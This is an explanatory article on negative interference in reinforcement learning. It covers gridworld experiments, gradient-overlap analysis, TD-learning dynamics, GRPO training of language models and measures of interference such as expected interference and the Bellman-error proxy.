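# Negative interference in reinforcement learning

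## Background: why an update for one state reaches others

Negative interference in reinforcement learning is the harm that learning in some situations does to an agent's predictions or behaviour in others. A reinforcement learning agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and adjusts itself by trial and error to collect more of them. In all but the smallest problems, the agent's knowledge is stored in one shared set of numbers, usually the weights of a neural network. Changing those numbers to improve the agent in one situation also changes what it does in others. The general term for this side effect is influence, and interference is its harmful form. The helpful form is usually called generalization or transfer, and no agent could cope with a large environment without it.

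### The Two-Room gridworld

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect in a gridworld, a simulated floor of square cells, with two unconnected rooms of 20 × 20 cells each. In room one the agent starts at the top left and should reach the bottom right as fast as possible. In room two it starts at the bottom right and should reach the top left, so the best actions in the two rooms are opposite. The agent's input contains its position and the room number, so it can always tell which room it is in, but it cannot control which room that is. One third of the way through training, the experimenters moved it from room one to room two and continued to measure how well its current behaviour would work in room one.

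One of the two agents they compared was a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Its performance in room one collapsed completely while it trained in room two. The other agent used tile coding, a hand-built description of the state. Several overlapping grids cover the space, each state falls into one tile of each grid, and the agent's estimate for a state is the sum of the weights attached to its tiles. The two rooms shared no tiles, and this agent's performance in room one stayed high throughout.

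*Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (Liu, White and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which the agent also returned to the first room. The rooms had continuous coordinates, and the agent had to go up and right in one and down and left in the other. It spent 10,000 steps in room one, just long enough to learn a nearly optimal route, then 70,000 steps in room two, far more than the task required, before returning to room one. The tile-coding agent suffered no interference from one room to the other. The DQN agents did badly, to a degree that depended on the optimizer, the rule that sets the size of each weight change. The agent using RMSProp did not recover the optimal policy, while the agent using Adam did, but more slowly than an agent starting from scratch.

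Both experiments were designed to provoke interference, so they cannot show how common it is elsewhere. They do rule out some explanations. The agent had the information it needed to tell the rooms apart, and the tile-coding result shows that a learner can master the second room without losing the first. The remaining explanation is the way the neural network shares its weights between the rooms. The tile-coding agent avoids interference by using separate tiles for each room, but this also means that nothing it learns in one room can help in the other. If both rooms had required the same route, it would have had to learn that route twice.

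### Values, targets and shared parameters

At each step, an agent observes a state, chooses an action, and receives a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of all rewards from the current step onward, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17. A value function gives the expected return from each state, and an action-value function Q(s, a) gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

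Q-learning, the method behind DQN, estimates these action values from single steps of experience. Suppose action a in state s brings reward r and leads to state s′. The agent computes

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. This quantity is the temporal-difference error, or TD error: the gap between the current estimate and a target formed from the reward and the discounted estimate at the next state. The agent then moves Q(s, a) some fraction of the way towards the target. Because the target contains one of the agent's own estimates, researchers call the procedure bootstrapping.

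Murphy works through an example with a column of three cells, a reward of 1 for stepping off the bottom, a discount of 0.9, and updates that set each estimate equal to its target. The first time the agent steps off the bottom, its estimate for that move becomes 1. The next time it steps from the second cell to the third, it receives no reward, but the target for that move is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The estimate for the second cell therefore rises too, so information about the reward travels backwards one cell at a time.

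In that example every pair of state and action has its own entry in a table, and rewriting one entry leaves the rest alone. Tables stop being practical when the states are camera images or game screens, since the agent will meet almost every such state for the first time. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula whose parameters all states share. The simplest kind describes each state s by a list of features x(s) and computes its value as a weighted sum, V(s) = w · x(s). A TD update at s adds α δ x(s) to the weights, where α is the step size. It follows that the estimate at any other state u changes by

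ΔV(u) = α δ x(s) · x(u).

The product x(s) · x(u) measures how much the features of the two states overlap, which determines how much of an update to one state carries over to the other. In a table, it is zero for every pair of different states. In tile coding, it is the number of tiles the two states share. With 16 grids and a step size of 1/160, an update moves the estimate for the trained state by one tenth of the TD error and the estimate for a neighbour that shares 8 of the 16 tiles by one twentieth. The estimate for a cell in the other room, which shares no tiles, does not change. A similar formula holds approximately for a neural network when steps are small, with the gradient of the network's output in place of the feature list. This gradient changes during training, so a designer cannot fix the overlap in advance as they can with tile coding.

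The formula does not take into account whether u *should* move in the same direction as s. In the Two-Room gridworld, the top-left corner of room two is next to the goal, while the top-left corner of room one is the point farthest from it. Training in room two's corner rightly raises its estimated value, but a network whose internal units respond mainly to position, and only weakly to the room number, will also raise the estimate for room one's corner, which is interference. Some conflict of this sort is unavoidable when there are many more states than parameters, because no setting of the weights can then fit every state exactly, and improving the fit for some states makes the fit worse for others.

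### Why a single task is enough

Interference also occurs outside reinforcement learning, where an update can reduce accuracy on other examples even if the learner samples independently from a fixed dataset. But according to Liu and colleagues, it usually leads to significant forgetting only when consecutive examples are similar, as they are in reinforcement learning or when a network learns several tasks in sequence. They give three reasons why an agent with only one task should still be vulnerable.

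A reinforcement learning agent's data are correlated in time. An agent exploring a building sees a hundred views of one corridor before it sees the next, and until then every update is based on that corridor. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes an agent that reaches a new and different level of a game and may lose its ability to play the earlier one.

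A reinforcement learning agent's policy keeps changing, and its training data change with it. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the paper that introduced DQN, gives the example of an agent that currently estimates moving left to be its best action. Most of its training samples then come from the left-hand side. If an update makes moving right look better, most samples come from the right instead, and the agent stops practising what it had learned about the left.

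In temporal-difference (TD) learning, the targets change during training. Bootstrapping makes the estimate at the next state part of the target, and an update at the current state can shift that estimate. Murphy compares the network to an animal "chasing its own tail" and gives a classic case where learning diverges, Baird's counterexample. It has seven states, eight weights and no reward, so setting every weight to zero gives exactly the right answer. TD learning nonetheless drives the weights towards infinity when the training data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. With data from the policy itself, TD learning on a linear value function provably converges to a good approximation. Divergence is a more extreme failure than interference, but it also depends on updates at one state changing the estimates at others.

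DQN has a remedy for each half of the problem. A replay buffer stores the most recent transitions, and the agent trains on random batches from it instead of on each new transition as it arrives. This breaks up runs of similar states and spreads training over data from many past versions of the policy. A target network, which is a copy of the value network refreshed only periodically, supplies the next-state estimates, so the targets don't shift between refreshes.

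Neither device protects a state that has dropped out of the buffer. Liu and colleagues compared agents with buffers of 100 to 2,000 transitions. A stay of 70,000 steps in room two would have replaced every transition from room one within the first few per cent of the visit, leaving no training data to maintain the old estimates. The collapse in room one is therefore compatible with replay working as intended on the data in the buffer.

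Liu and colleagues caution that the three reasons are conventional wisdom. The reasons are plausible, but testing them in environments harder to analyze than two empty rooms requires a measure of interference that researchers can compute while the agent learns.

### Policy gradients and language models

Value estimates are not the only thing an agent can learn. Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters θ of the policy itself, which gives each action a probability π(a | s). After taking action a in state s, the agent changes its parameters by

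Δθ = α · A · ∇ log π(a | s).

The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more probable, and the advantage A measures how much better the action was than a baseline, such as the average result. The update raises the action's probability when A is positive and lowers it when A is negative. Subtracting the baseline makes the updates less noisy.

Murphy notes that these methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, whereas Q-learning with function approximation may diverge. However, they improve the expected return averaged over starting states, which can rise even as the return from some of those states falls. States also share parameters as widely as before, so substantial interference is still possible.

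Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses policy gradients to train a language model on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The prompt is the state, the model's complete answer is the action, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In Murphy's terms this is a contextual bandit, a problem in which an action affects the reward but not the next state. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) instead treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as a separate action. Under either description, all prompts share the same weights, so an update for one problem can change the answers to others.

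The sources of trouble in the Two-Room gridworld carry over to different degrees. In the whole-answer view, the model doesn't have to estimate the value of a next state, so bootstrapping and its moving targets disappear. Trainers can shuffle the prompts to weaken the correlation between successive examples. But the model still trains on answers it has generated itself (on-policy sampling), so what it has learned so far still determines what it can learn from next.

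Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. If the model produces eight answers to a problem and two are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so the advantages sum to zero over the group. The usual version then divides them by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43 here, giving +1.73 and −0.58. The update raises the probability of the two correct answers and lowers the probability of the other six.

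If all eight answers are wrong, the mean reward is 0, every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, and the group contributes no learning signal. The same is true if all eight are correct, since each advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. Hard problems often produce groups with no correct answers. If each answer has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that all eight are wrong is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The model's ability on such a problem still changes, because other problems in the same batch do have a signal, and their updates change weights that the hard problem also depends on. Leaving aside any penalty for drifting from the original model, only these updates can make the model more or less likely to solve the hard problem when its own group has no signal.

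*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO raises the probability of success above that of the reference model, which is normally the model before this training. If the trained policy only approximates the ideal solution, its success rate stays close to the predicted value as long as the approximation, sampling and optimization errors are small. Interference between problems could make those errors large, and the theorem does not guarantee improvement on every problem in a mixed training set.

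Researchers usually report progress as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that is right a quarter of the time has a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@8 of about 0.90. When k is large, pass@k approximates coverage, the share of problems that the model can solve at least once in many attempts.

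The choice of k determines whether interference is visible. If training changes a model's probabilities of solving two test problems from 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.9 and 0, average pass@1 rises from 0.30 to 0.45, which conceals the loss of the second problem. Average pass@32 reveals the loss by falling from 0.98 to 0.50. This fall alone would not prove that training on the first problem caused the loss, since training on the second might have gone wrong by itself.

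### Interference, forgetting and loss of plasticity

The term "interference" came into neural-network research from the psychology of memory, through a 1989 paper by McCloskey and Cohen. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their best-known experiment. A small network learned the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, then practised the 17 that include a two. Within one to five rounds of practice on the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network could not answer any of the old sums. People also forget old word pairs when they learn new ones that clash with them, but they do so gradually. McCloskey and Cohen therefore distinguished "the mere occurrence of interference", which researchers expected, from catastrophic interference, which had received little attention.

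French traces the problem to the single set of shared weights, which also allows networks to generalize. Early researchers reduced the damage by making the internal representations of different inputs overlap less, at some cost to generalization. Tile coding makes the same trade-off in the two rooms. French also reports that in domains with a great deal of regular structure, a network first trained on a random sample of the domain no longer suffered catastrophic interference, apparently because new examples resembled ones it already handled. Language models receive very broad training of this sort before reinforcement learning, which is some reason to expect milder effects there, although the evidence comes from tiny networks. Broad training had not solved the general problem by 2024, when *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* still described deep networks as almost completely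 lacking the ability to learn continually.

It is useful to distinguish interference from forgetting, although many writers use the terms as synonyms. Interference occurs whenever an update for one state makes the network perform worse in another, even if the effect is slight and disappears at the next step. Catastrophic forgetting is severe, lasting interference. Plasticity loss is a separate failure in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn anything new, whether or not it retains what it learned before.

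Poor performance on an old task does not alone reveal which of these has occurred. French describes an early test that measured how long a network took to relearn the old material. Networks that seemed to have lost everything often recovered it very quickly, so much of the knowledge must have survived in the weights, although later work found cases in which it had not. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the DQN with Adam relearned room one more slowly than a beginner would, even though complete forgetting should leave an agent no worse off than a beginner. Plasticity loss would explain this, but so would weights so specialized for room two that the agent first had to undo them, or a replay buffer still holding room-two data. The learning curves are not enough to tell these explanations apart. In their later paper, Liu and colleagues list loss of capacity under moving targets among the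 known failures of deep reinforcement learning agents, and suggest that interference may play a role in it.

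## Interference as conflict between gradients

The learning curves from the Two-Room gridworld combine the effects of thousands of updates, so they leave several explanations open. The effect of a single update is easier to determine. If the step is small, this effect depends on the product of two gradients, and the sign of that product distinguishes interference from helpful generalization.

### The effect of one small step

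Let J(B) be the loss at state B, a number that measures how wrong the network is there. Its gradient ∇J(B) lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. A training step on a different state, A, moves the weights θ a short way in the direction that reduces A's loss:

θ′ = θ − α ∇J(A),

where α is the step size. Over a short distance, a smooth function changes by roughly its gradient times the displacement, which is the first-order term of its Taylor expansion. The loss at B therefore changes by

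J(B) after − J(B) before ≈ ∇J(B) · (θ′ − θ) = −α ∇J(A) · ∇J(B).

The error in this approximation is of order α², so halving the step divides it by about four. The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step on A also lowers the loss at B, but if it is negative, the step raises B's loss, which is interference. The dot product is symmetric, so to first order a step on B would raise A's loss by the same amount.

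*Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) calls this product interference whether it is positive (constructive) or negative (destructive), so the term covers helpful as well as harmful influence.

They also split the product into three factors. Suppose the loss is half the squared gap between a target y and the network's estimate V. Its gradient is then −δ ∇V, where δ = y − V is the error, and

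∇J(A) · ∇J(B) = δ(A) × [∇V(A) · ∇V(B)] × δ(B).

The middle factor is the overlap of the two output gradients, which for a linear value function is the dot product x(A) · x(B). Whether B benefits also depends on the two errors, because an update that moves both estimates in the same direction helps B only if both errors have the same sign.

### A worked example

Suppose state A has the features (1, 1) and state B has the features (0, 1). Both weights start at zero, so both estimates are 0. The target at A is 1. A step of size 0.5 adds 0.5 × 1 × (1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5) to the weights. The estimate at A becomes 1, which matches the target. The estimate at B rises to 0.5 because B shares the second feature.

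If the target at B is −1, the step raises the loss there from ½ × 1² = 0.5 to ½ × 1.5² = 1.125. If the target is +1, the same step reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.125. If A had the features (1, 0), which share nothing with B's, the estimate at B would stay at 0 and its loss at 0.5 for either target.

| Features of A | Target at B | Overlap | Predicted loss at B | Actual loss at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
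| (1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.125 |
| (1, 1) | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| (1, 0) | −1 or +1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two rows have the same overlap and opposite outcomes, so a large overlap is not in itself a sign of harm.

In both of those rows the first-order prediction is too low by 0.125. For a squared error in a linear model, the missing term is half the square of the distance that B's estimate moved, here ½ × 0.5². This term is never negative, so the first-order formula understates damage and overstates benefit. With a large step, it can predict that the loss will fall when it actually rises. If the target at B were 0.2, the gradients would still point the same way, but the estimate would overshoot from 0 to 0.5 and the loss would rise from 0.02 to 0.045.

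With bootstrapping, the target at B may depend on the same weights as the estimate. A step on A then moves the estimate at B in proportion to the overlap between A and B, and moves B's target in proportion to γ times the overlap between A and the state that follows B. The TD error at B changes by the difference between these two movements, which mostly cancel if A overlaps equally with both states. A target network keeps B's target fixed until the network's next refresh.

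### Dot products, cosines and overlap

A dot product depends on the lengths of the two gradients as well as the angle between them. Dividing by the lengths leaves the cosine of the angle, which runs from −1 for opposite gradients to 1 for parallel ones. In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) studied ordinary classifiers using two measures of stiffness, the average cosine and the average sign of the dot product. They froze networks at several stages of training and compared gradients for pairs of images, typically from a fixed set of about 500. Early on, an update for one image helped only images of the same class. The benefit later spread to other classes, but once the network began to overfit, both measures fell towards zero. By then the network was learning details so specific to single images that an update for one no longer had a consistent effect on the others.

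The cosine does not measure the size of the effect. In the worked example with a target of −1 at B, the dot product of the two loss gradients is −1 and their cosine is about −0.71. If the target at B were −0.01, the dot product would shrink to −0.01 and the first-order damage would be a hundred times smaller, but the cosine would still be about −0.71. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) criticizes cosine measures because they amplify small gradients and are hard to connect to the change in loss that a training step produces. By contrast, a few examples with very long gradients can dominate an average of dot products.

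Cosines are most useful for comparing training signals on different scales. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) applies the same three-factor split to language models that learn from a reward and from imitating a teacher model, and treats the angle between the two gradients separately from their relative length. It also notes that an overall product near zero can hide conflicts, since positive and negative contributions from different positions in the text cancel. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) gives an example in which the cosine between a model's gradients for mathematics and for question answering stayed close to zero throughout training, although its performance in mathematics later dropped. Separate cosines for each part of the network showed consistent conflict in some parts and consistent agreement in others. The paper treats this only as a hint about where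 the damage arose, but it means a near-zero cosine for the whole model is weak evidence that interference is absent.

Researchers can also leave out the errors and measure only the overlap of the output gradients. Bengio and colleagues call this function interference, as opposed to loss interference. They prefer it for comparing agents because the loss shifts as the policy changes, while they found the overlap to be more stable. The overlaps for all pairs of states form a matrix called the neural tangent kernel, which describes how predictions evolve in an infinitely wide network. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, 2026) extended this theory to TD learning with changing batches and targets, and checked it on a small grid environment. Because the overlap leaves out the errors, it measures how strongly states influence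 each other but not whether that influence helps or harms learning.

### Overlap and memorization in value-based agents

A network with very little overlap is safe from interference, but it has to learn each state almost from scratch. Bengio and colleagues argue that TD learning tends to produce networks of this kind. They call these "low-interference" solutions, which here means low influence.

Their first experiment turned image classification into a reinforcement learning problem. The agent begins with an 8 × 8 pixel window at the centre of a picture. At each step it can move the window 8 pixels in one of four directions, which uncovers more of the picture, or name one of ten classes. The episode ends when it names the correct class or after 20 steps. One group of agents learned action values with a variant of DQN, and another used REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method without value estimates.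 For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary classifiers of the same architecture on the same two image datasets, SVHN and CIFAR-10. They varied the size of the networks and the number of training images, from 20 to 50,000.

They then compared each network's overlap with its generalization gap, which is how much better it did on training images than on new ones. Given enough training data, the value-based agents showed a strong negative correlation, so among agents trained on the same number of images, those with less overlap generalized worse. Classifiers tended to show the reverse. The correlations were weak for the policy-gradient agents, except for one of −0.60 on CIFAR-10 with 100 images. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a value network with little overlap has often memorized its training data, whereas a classifier with little overlap tends to generalize well.

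This experiment is not strong evidence against bootstrapping in particular. When the researchers pooled all training-set sizes, the correlation was above 0.9 for classifiers but too weak to show a clear trend for value-based agents. Two ordinary regression tasks, without bootstrapping, also gave weak negative correlations in the pooled data, so some of the contrast may come from predicting numbers instead of classes. The number of training images also accounted for nearly all the variation in the gap, except in the policy-gradient runs.

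Their Atari experiments are more informative because they changed the targets while keeping the data the same. The researchers trained new networks on recorded games played by a well-trained agent. They measured how an update for one moment of a game changed the TD loss at moments up to 30 steps before or after it, averaging over three games with ten runs each. With fixed targets, which came from the actual returns or the trained agent's value estimates, an update usually reduced the loss at nearby moments, especially within 10 steps. With Q-learning targets, the reduction was less than a tenth as large and faded faster with distance.

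With RMSProp and plain gradient descent, the average update had a slightly harmful effect on neighbouring moments. RMSProp also did worse than Adam in the Two-Room gridworld, but the two experiments are so different that this is at most suggestive.

A further comparison used TD(λ), which mixes bootstrapped targets with longer stretches of observed reward. At λ = 0 it is ordinary TD learning, and as λ approaches 1, the target approaches the full observed return. On recordings of Ms. Pac-Man, higher values of λ made the gradients at neighbouring moments more similar, and at high enough values an update reduced the loss at those moments more than a Q-learning update did. This is the most direct support for the view that bootstrapping reduces how much an update at one moment helps at others, although it comes from one game with five runs per setting.

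The three-factor formula suggests a reason. Neighbouring moments in a game look alike, so their output gradients normally overlap, and an update for one helps the other if their errors have the same sign. Bengio and colleagues compare two sequences of value estimates, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, in a game with no rewards and no discounting. Each estimate differs by 1 from the next one, which serves as its target, so the TD errors are equally large in both sequences. In the first sequence, every estimate is below its target, so an update that raises one estimate and its neighbours moves them all closer to their targets. In the second, the errors alternate in sign, so the same update moves half of the estimates further from their targets.

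In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers measured how often the TD error changed sign within runs of five consecutive states. Networks with both frequent sign changes and a large overlap performed much worse than the others. A much smaller step size reduced the problem but required many more updates. The researchers suspect that frequent sign changes also reduce the overlap over time, but they say they lack a full explanation of the mechanism.

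### Why early targets may discourage sharing

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the tendency to memorize to the order in which TD learning corrects different kinds of error. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and every value estimate is 10 too low. The target at each state includes the discounted estimate at the next state, so it is 9.9 too low, and the TD error is only 0.1. If the estimates instead alternate between 10 too low and 10 too high from one state to the next, the target for a low estimate is 9.9 too high, and the TD error is 19.9. The estimates are equally wrong in both cases, but the learning signal is 199 times stronger for the jagged error than for the smooth one.

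The general result concerns a table of values under a fixed policy. It breaks the error down into patterns, each of which has an expected value at the next state equal to λ times its value at the current state. (This λ is an eigenvalue of the policy's transition matrix and has nothing to do with TD(λ).) After training for a time t, the share of a pattern that remains is

exp(−t(1 − γλ)).

When γ is 0.99, a pattern that is constant across states (λ = 1) shrinks at a rate of 0.01, while one that flips sign at every step (λ = −1) shrinks at a rate of 1.99. If the agent learns from full returns instead, every pattern shrinks at the same rate.

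Neural networks tend to give similar inputs similar values, which helps most with the smooth part of the value function. Under TD learning, however, this part appears in the estimates only late in training. Lyle and colleagues argue that a network that has to fit jagged targets first will learn to treat neighbouring states as unrelated, and may keep doing so. To illustrate this, they trained networks on rapidly oscillating functions before training them on a value function. These networks interpolated poorly between their training states.

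To test the idea in full-sized agents, they took a sample of states, made one optimizer step for each, and recorded how much the predictions at all the others changed. The approximate rank of the resulting matrix, which they call the update rank, measures how independently the network treats the states. A lookup table has full rank because each update changes only its own entry, while a model with a single parameter has rank one because every update changes all predictions in the same pattern. Unlike a gradient product, the update rank includes the effect of the optimizer, but neither measure distinguishes good changes from bad ones.

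In DQN agents trained on Atari games with frequent rewards, the update rank rose well above its value in an untrained network. In agents that received no reward, it stayed low, as the theory predicts. Other experiments used ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and agents with separate networks for the policy (the actor) and the value function (the critic). Early in training, the critics that received only TD gradients had the highest update rank and the actors had the lowest. Later, the actors sometimes overtook these critics, so the contrast between value-based and policy-gradient learning is clearest early in training.

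If jagged early targets cause poor generalization, a fresh network trained to copy a finished agent should generalize better than the agent itself. Lyle and colleagues found this in several ProcGen games, and on Atari the copies also chose actions more consistently when the researchers added noise to the screen. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022), a longer account, however, reports mixed results in the games where the original agents had the largest generalization gaps.

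A critic may also memorize because of what it has to predict. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared agents whose actor and critic share a network with agents that use separate networks. On ProcGen, separating the networks reduced the information in the actor's representation about which training level the agent was in by 20%, and increased it in the critic's by 35%. This fits the pattern that Lyle and colleagues found, but Garcin, McInroe and colleagues attribute it to the different tasks of the two networks. Knowing the level can help a critic predict future reward, while an actor needs only enough information to choose the right action.

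Other evidence suggests that TD learning does not always generalize worse. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents that move boxes around a grid could combine familiar pieces of behaviour to reach new goals. TD methods did slightly better than methods trained on full returns, but enlarging the value network improved both far more than switching from one to the other did. Combining known pieces is only one kind of generalization, and bootstrapping may be particularly suited to it. Still, the result is evidence against a general rule that TD learning memorizes, and it suggests that larger networks may overcome some weaknesses seen in small ones.

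Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, found a form of overlap that grew during training. They trained value networks on a fixed 1% sample of an earlier agent's experience in two Atari games and tracked the dot product between the last-layer features of each state-action pair and those of the next. Under Q-learning and TD learning, the dot product kept rising even after the average value estimate had settled, and runs with this growth typically ended in poor performance. It stayed low when the network learned from observed returns. It also stayed low under offline SARSA, which bootstraps only from actions that appear in the data, so bootstrapping alone cannot explain the growth.

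The conflict with Lyle and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Kumar and colleagues measured features of consecutive states, while the update rank describes a broad sample of states. They also note that the dot product of these features can rise because the features grow longer, even if they are no better aligned. Lyle adds that a term in the theory that favours overlap between successive states matters more when the agent learns from a fixed dataset. Together, the studies support the claim that TD learning changes how a network shares what it learns between states, in ways that often harm generalization, but they do not show that it always reduces overlap.

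### Lookup tables and incompatible goals

Low interference is a poor goal on its own. A lookup table has no overlap and therefore no interference, but Lyle points out that a network without any influence between states could not generalize at all. In the worked example, separate entries for A and B would protect B when its target is −1, but when its target is +1, B would lose the improvement from 0.5 to 0.125 that it gets from A's update.

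The formula shows that the trade-off is not strict, since a network could in principle share weights only between states whose errors agree. Some methods encourage this by rewarding aligned gradients. This is difficult because the errors keep changing, so two states whose errors agree now may later need opposite updates.

The opposite case arises when the same observation calls for different behaviour in different tasks. In *Same State, Different Task*, Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) use "interference" only for this case, where the tasks are incompatible for a single model, and call lost performance on old tasks "forgetting". By their definition, the collapse in the Two-Room gridworld would be forgetting, because the agent could see which room it was in and one network could have represented both routes.

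When A and B are the same input, their output gradients are identical, and the overlap is the squared length of that gradient. This is zero only if the network cannot learn anything about the input. If one task's target is +1 and the other's is −1, and both are equally common, the best single estimate is 0, which leaves a loss of 0.5 on each. Any small step that improves one makes the other worse. A larger network has the same limit, since it still gives one output for one input.

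Kessler and colleagues demonstrated this with a pendulum that the agent had to hold at +90° in one task and at −90° in the other. The agent could not observe which task it was in. When it replayed experience from both tasks, it learned to hold the pendulum at 0°, a compromise that was wrong for both. Replay could not help because the buffer contained the same states and actions with contradictory rewards.

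They also trained agents on five small mazes whose starting views could look identical. The replay agent scored 0.01 out of a maximum of about 1, even though its buffer was large enough to hold data from every maze. An agent with a separate output layer for each maze scored 0.85 when the researchers told it which maze it was in, and 0.59 when it had to work this out from its prediction errors. The separate layers allowed different outputs for identical views, but the mazes still shared the layers beneath. When the researchers removed a penalty that protected those shared weights from large changes, the score of the agent that knew its maze fell from 0.85 to 0.45.

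## Interference as measured loss of accuracy

The product of two gradients predicts the effect of a small training step. A researcher can also measure the effect directly by testing the agent before and after the step. This is easy in supervised learning, where a stored test set provides the correct answers. A reinforcement learning agent has no such test set, so the researcher has to choose what to measure (the agent's behaviour, its value estimates or its fit to its own targets) and over which states. The same update can count as harmful under one choice and helpful under another.

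### Loss of return

In their 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues begin with an agent that evaluates a fixed policy π. The true action values Q^π are then fixed too, and interference is a rise in the average squared gap between them and the agent's estimates. This definition breaks down when the agent also improves its policy, because Q^π changes whenever the policy does. A fair comparison needs a reference point that stays still, and the authors choose Q*, the action values of the best possible policy. They call the average shortfall the optimality residual:

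OR = E[Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a)].

Here π is the agent's greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value. The average runs over states and actions that the researcher chooses, such as the starting states with a random first action. Expected interference (EI) is the change in this residual after one update. If π′ is the greedy policy after the update, then

EI = E[Q^π(s, a) − Q^π′(s, a)].

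Q* cancels, so nobody has to know it. Despite its name, EI is negative when the update improves the policy.

That leaves the returns of two actual policies, which a researcher can estimate by running each policy many times from the same starting points. This requires a simulator and a lot of computation, because a single update usually changes the average return by much less than returns vary by chance from run to run. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 10 and an update lowers their average by 0.1. With n runs of each policy, the standard error of the difference is 10√(2/n). Reducing it to 0.1, the size of the effect, takes 20,000 runs of each policy for a single update.

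EI can also detect damage late. If the estimates for two actions change from 5 and 3 to 3.1 and 3, the greedy policy still takes the first action and EI is zero, although another small error could now reverse that choice.

To describe a whole training run, a researcher has to summarize thousands of these values. The mean is a poor summary because improvements offset losses. For example, one agent might improve its return by 1 in nine updates out of ten and lower it by 9 in the tenth, while another improves its return by 3 in half its updates and lowers it by 3 in the other half. Both have a mean EI of zero. Liu and colleagues therefore use two other statistics. Expected Tail Interference is the mean of the worst 10% of values, which is 9 for the first agent and 3 for the second. Interference Dispersion is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which is 0 for the first agent and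 6 for the second. Dispersion therefore does not reflect rare, large losses. It was close to zero in their Two-Room experiments.

### A proxy based on the Bellman error

A cheaper measure only has to rise and fall with EI. Liu and colleagues chose one based on the Bellman error, which is the TD error averaged over all the rewards and next states that can follow an action. If the Bellman error is zero everywhere, the estimates equal Q* and the greedy policy is optimal. If it is small, the policy cannot be arbitrarily bad, because

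OR ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × C × (average size of the Bellman error).

The concentration coefficient C compares the states and actions that a sequence of policies could reach with those in the test data. It is at least 1, and it can be infinite if the agent could reach situations that never occur in the data.

This guarantee is weak in practice. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 200. In Cart-pole, a standard task in which the agent earns 1 for each step it balances a pole on a moving cart, the discounted return cannot exceed 100. Even with C = 1, an average Bellman error of 0.5 gives a bound of 100, which every policy satisfies. The bound also limits the level of the residual, while interference is a change in it, and a reduction in the bound does not prove that the residual has fallen. *Toward Understanding Catastrophic Interference in Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yao and White, 2019),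 the workshop paper that began this line of work, already noted that the bound might be loose. The theory motivates the proxy, but the case for using it depends on experiments.

The proxy is the average change in squared TD error over a set of stored transitions, which the researcher has to choose. Liu and colleagues tried three versions in the 2020 paper. The first used the agent's most recent transitions. The second used a reservoir, an approximately uniform sample of everything the agent had experienced. The third used the same reservoir but weighted a transition t steps into its episode by (1 − γ)γᵗ, to imitate the discounting of future states in the bound. With γ = 0.99, a transition 100 steps into an episode counts 37% as much as the first transition.

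This choice can determine whether the proxy detects any loss of accuracy. In the 2020 Two-Room experiment, the latest 1,000 transitions at the end of the long stay in room two would all come from that room, so an average over them could not reveal any loss in room one. A reservoir of the same size would contain about 125 transitions from room one, because the agent had spent an eighth of its time there.

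To validate the proxy, Liu and colleagues compared it with EI computed from rollouts, for a DQN agent and a tile-coding agent in the Two-Room and Cart-pole environments. They tested 1,000 transitions at regular intervals during the second half of training and combined ten runs. The two measures correlated strongly, most clearly in Cart-pole. The three sampling methods performed similarly, though the reservoir did slightly better.

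The proxy also did better than two more elaborate alternatives. One estimated the change in Bellman error with a kernel method, whose computation grows with the square of the number of transitions, so it used only 100. The other estimated the value of each policy from stored data instead of rollouts. It is very sensitive to estimation error because it subtracts the values of two nearly identical policies.

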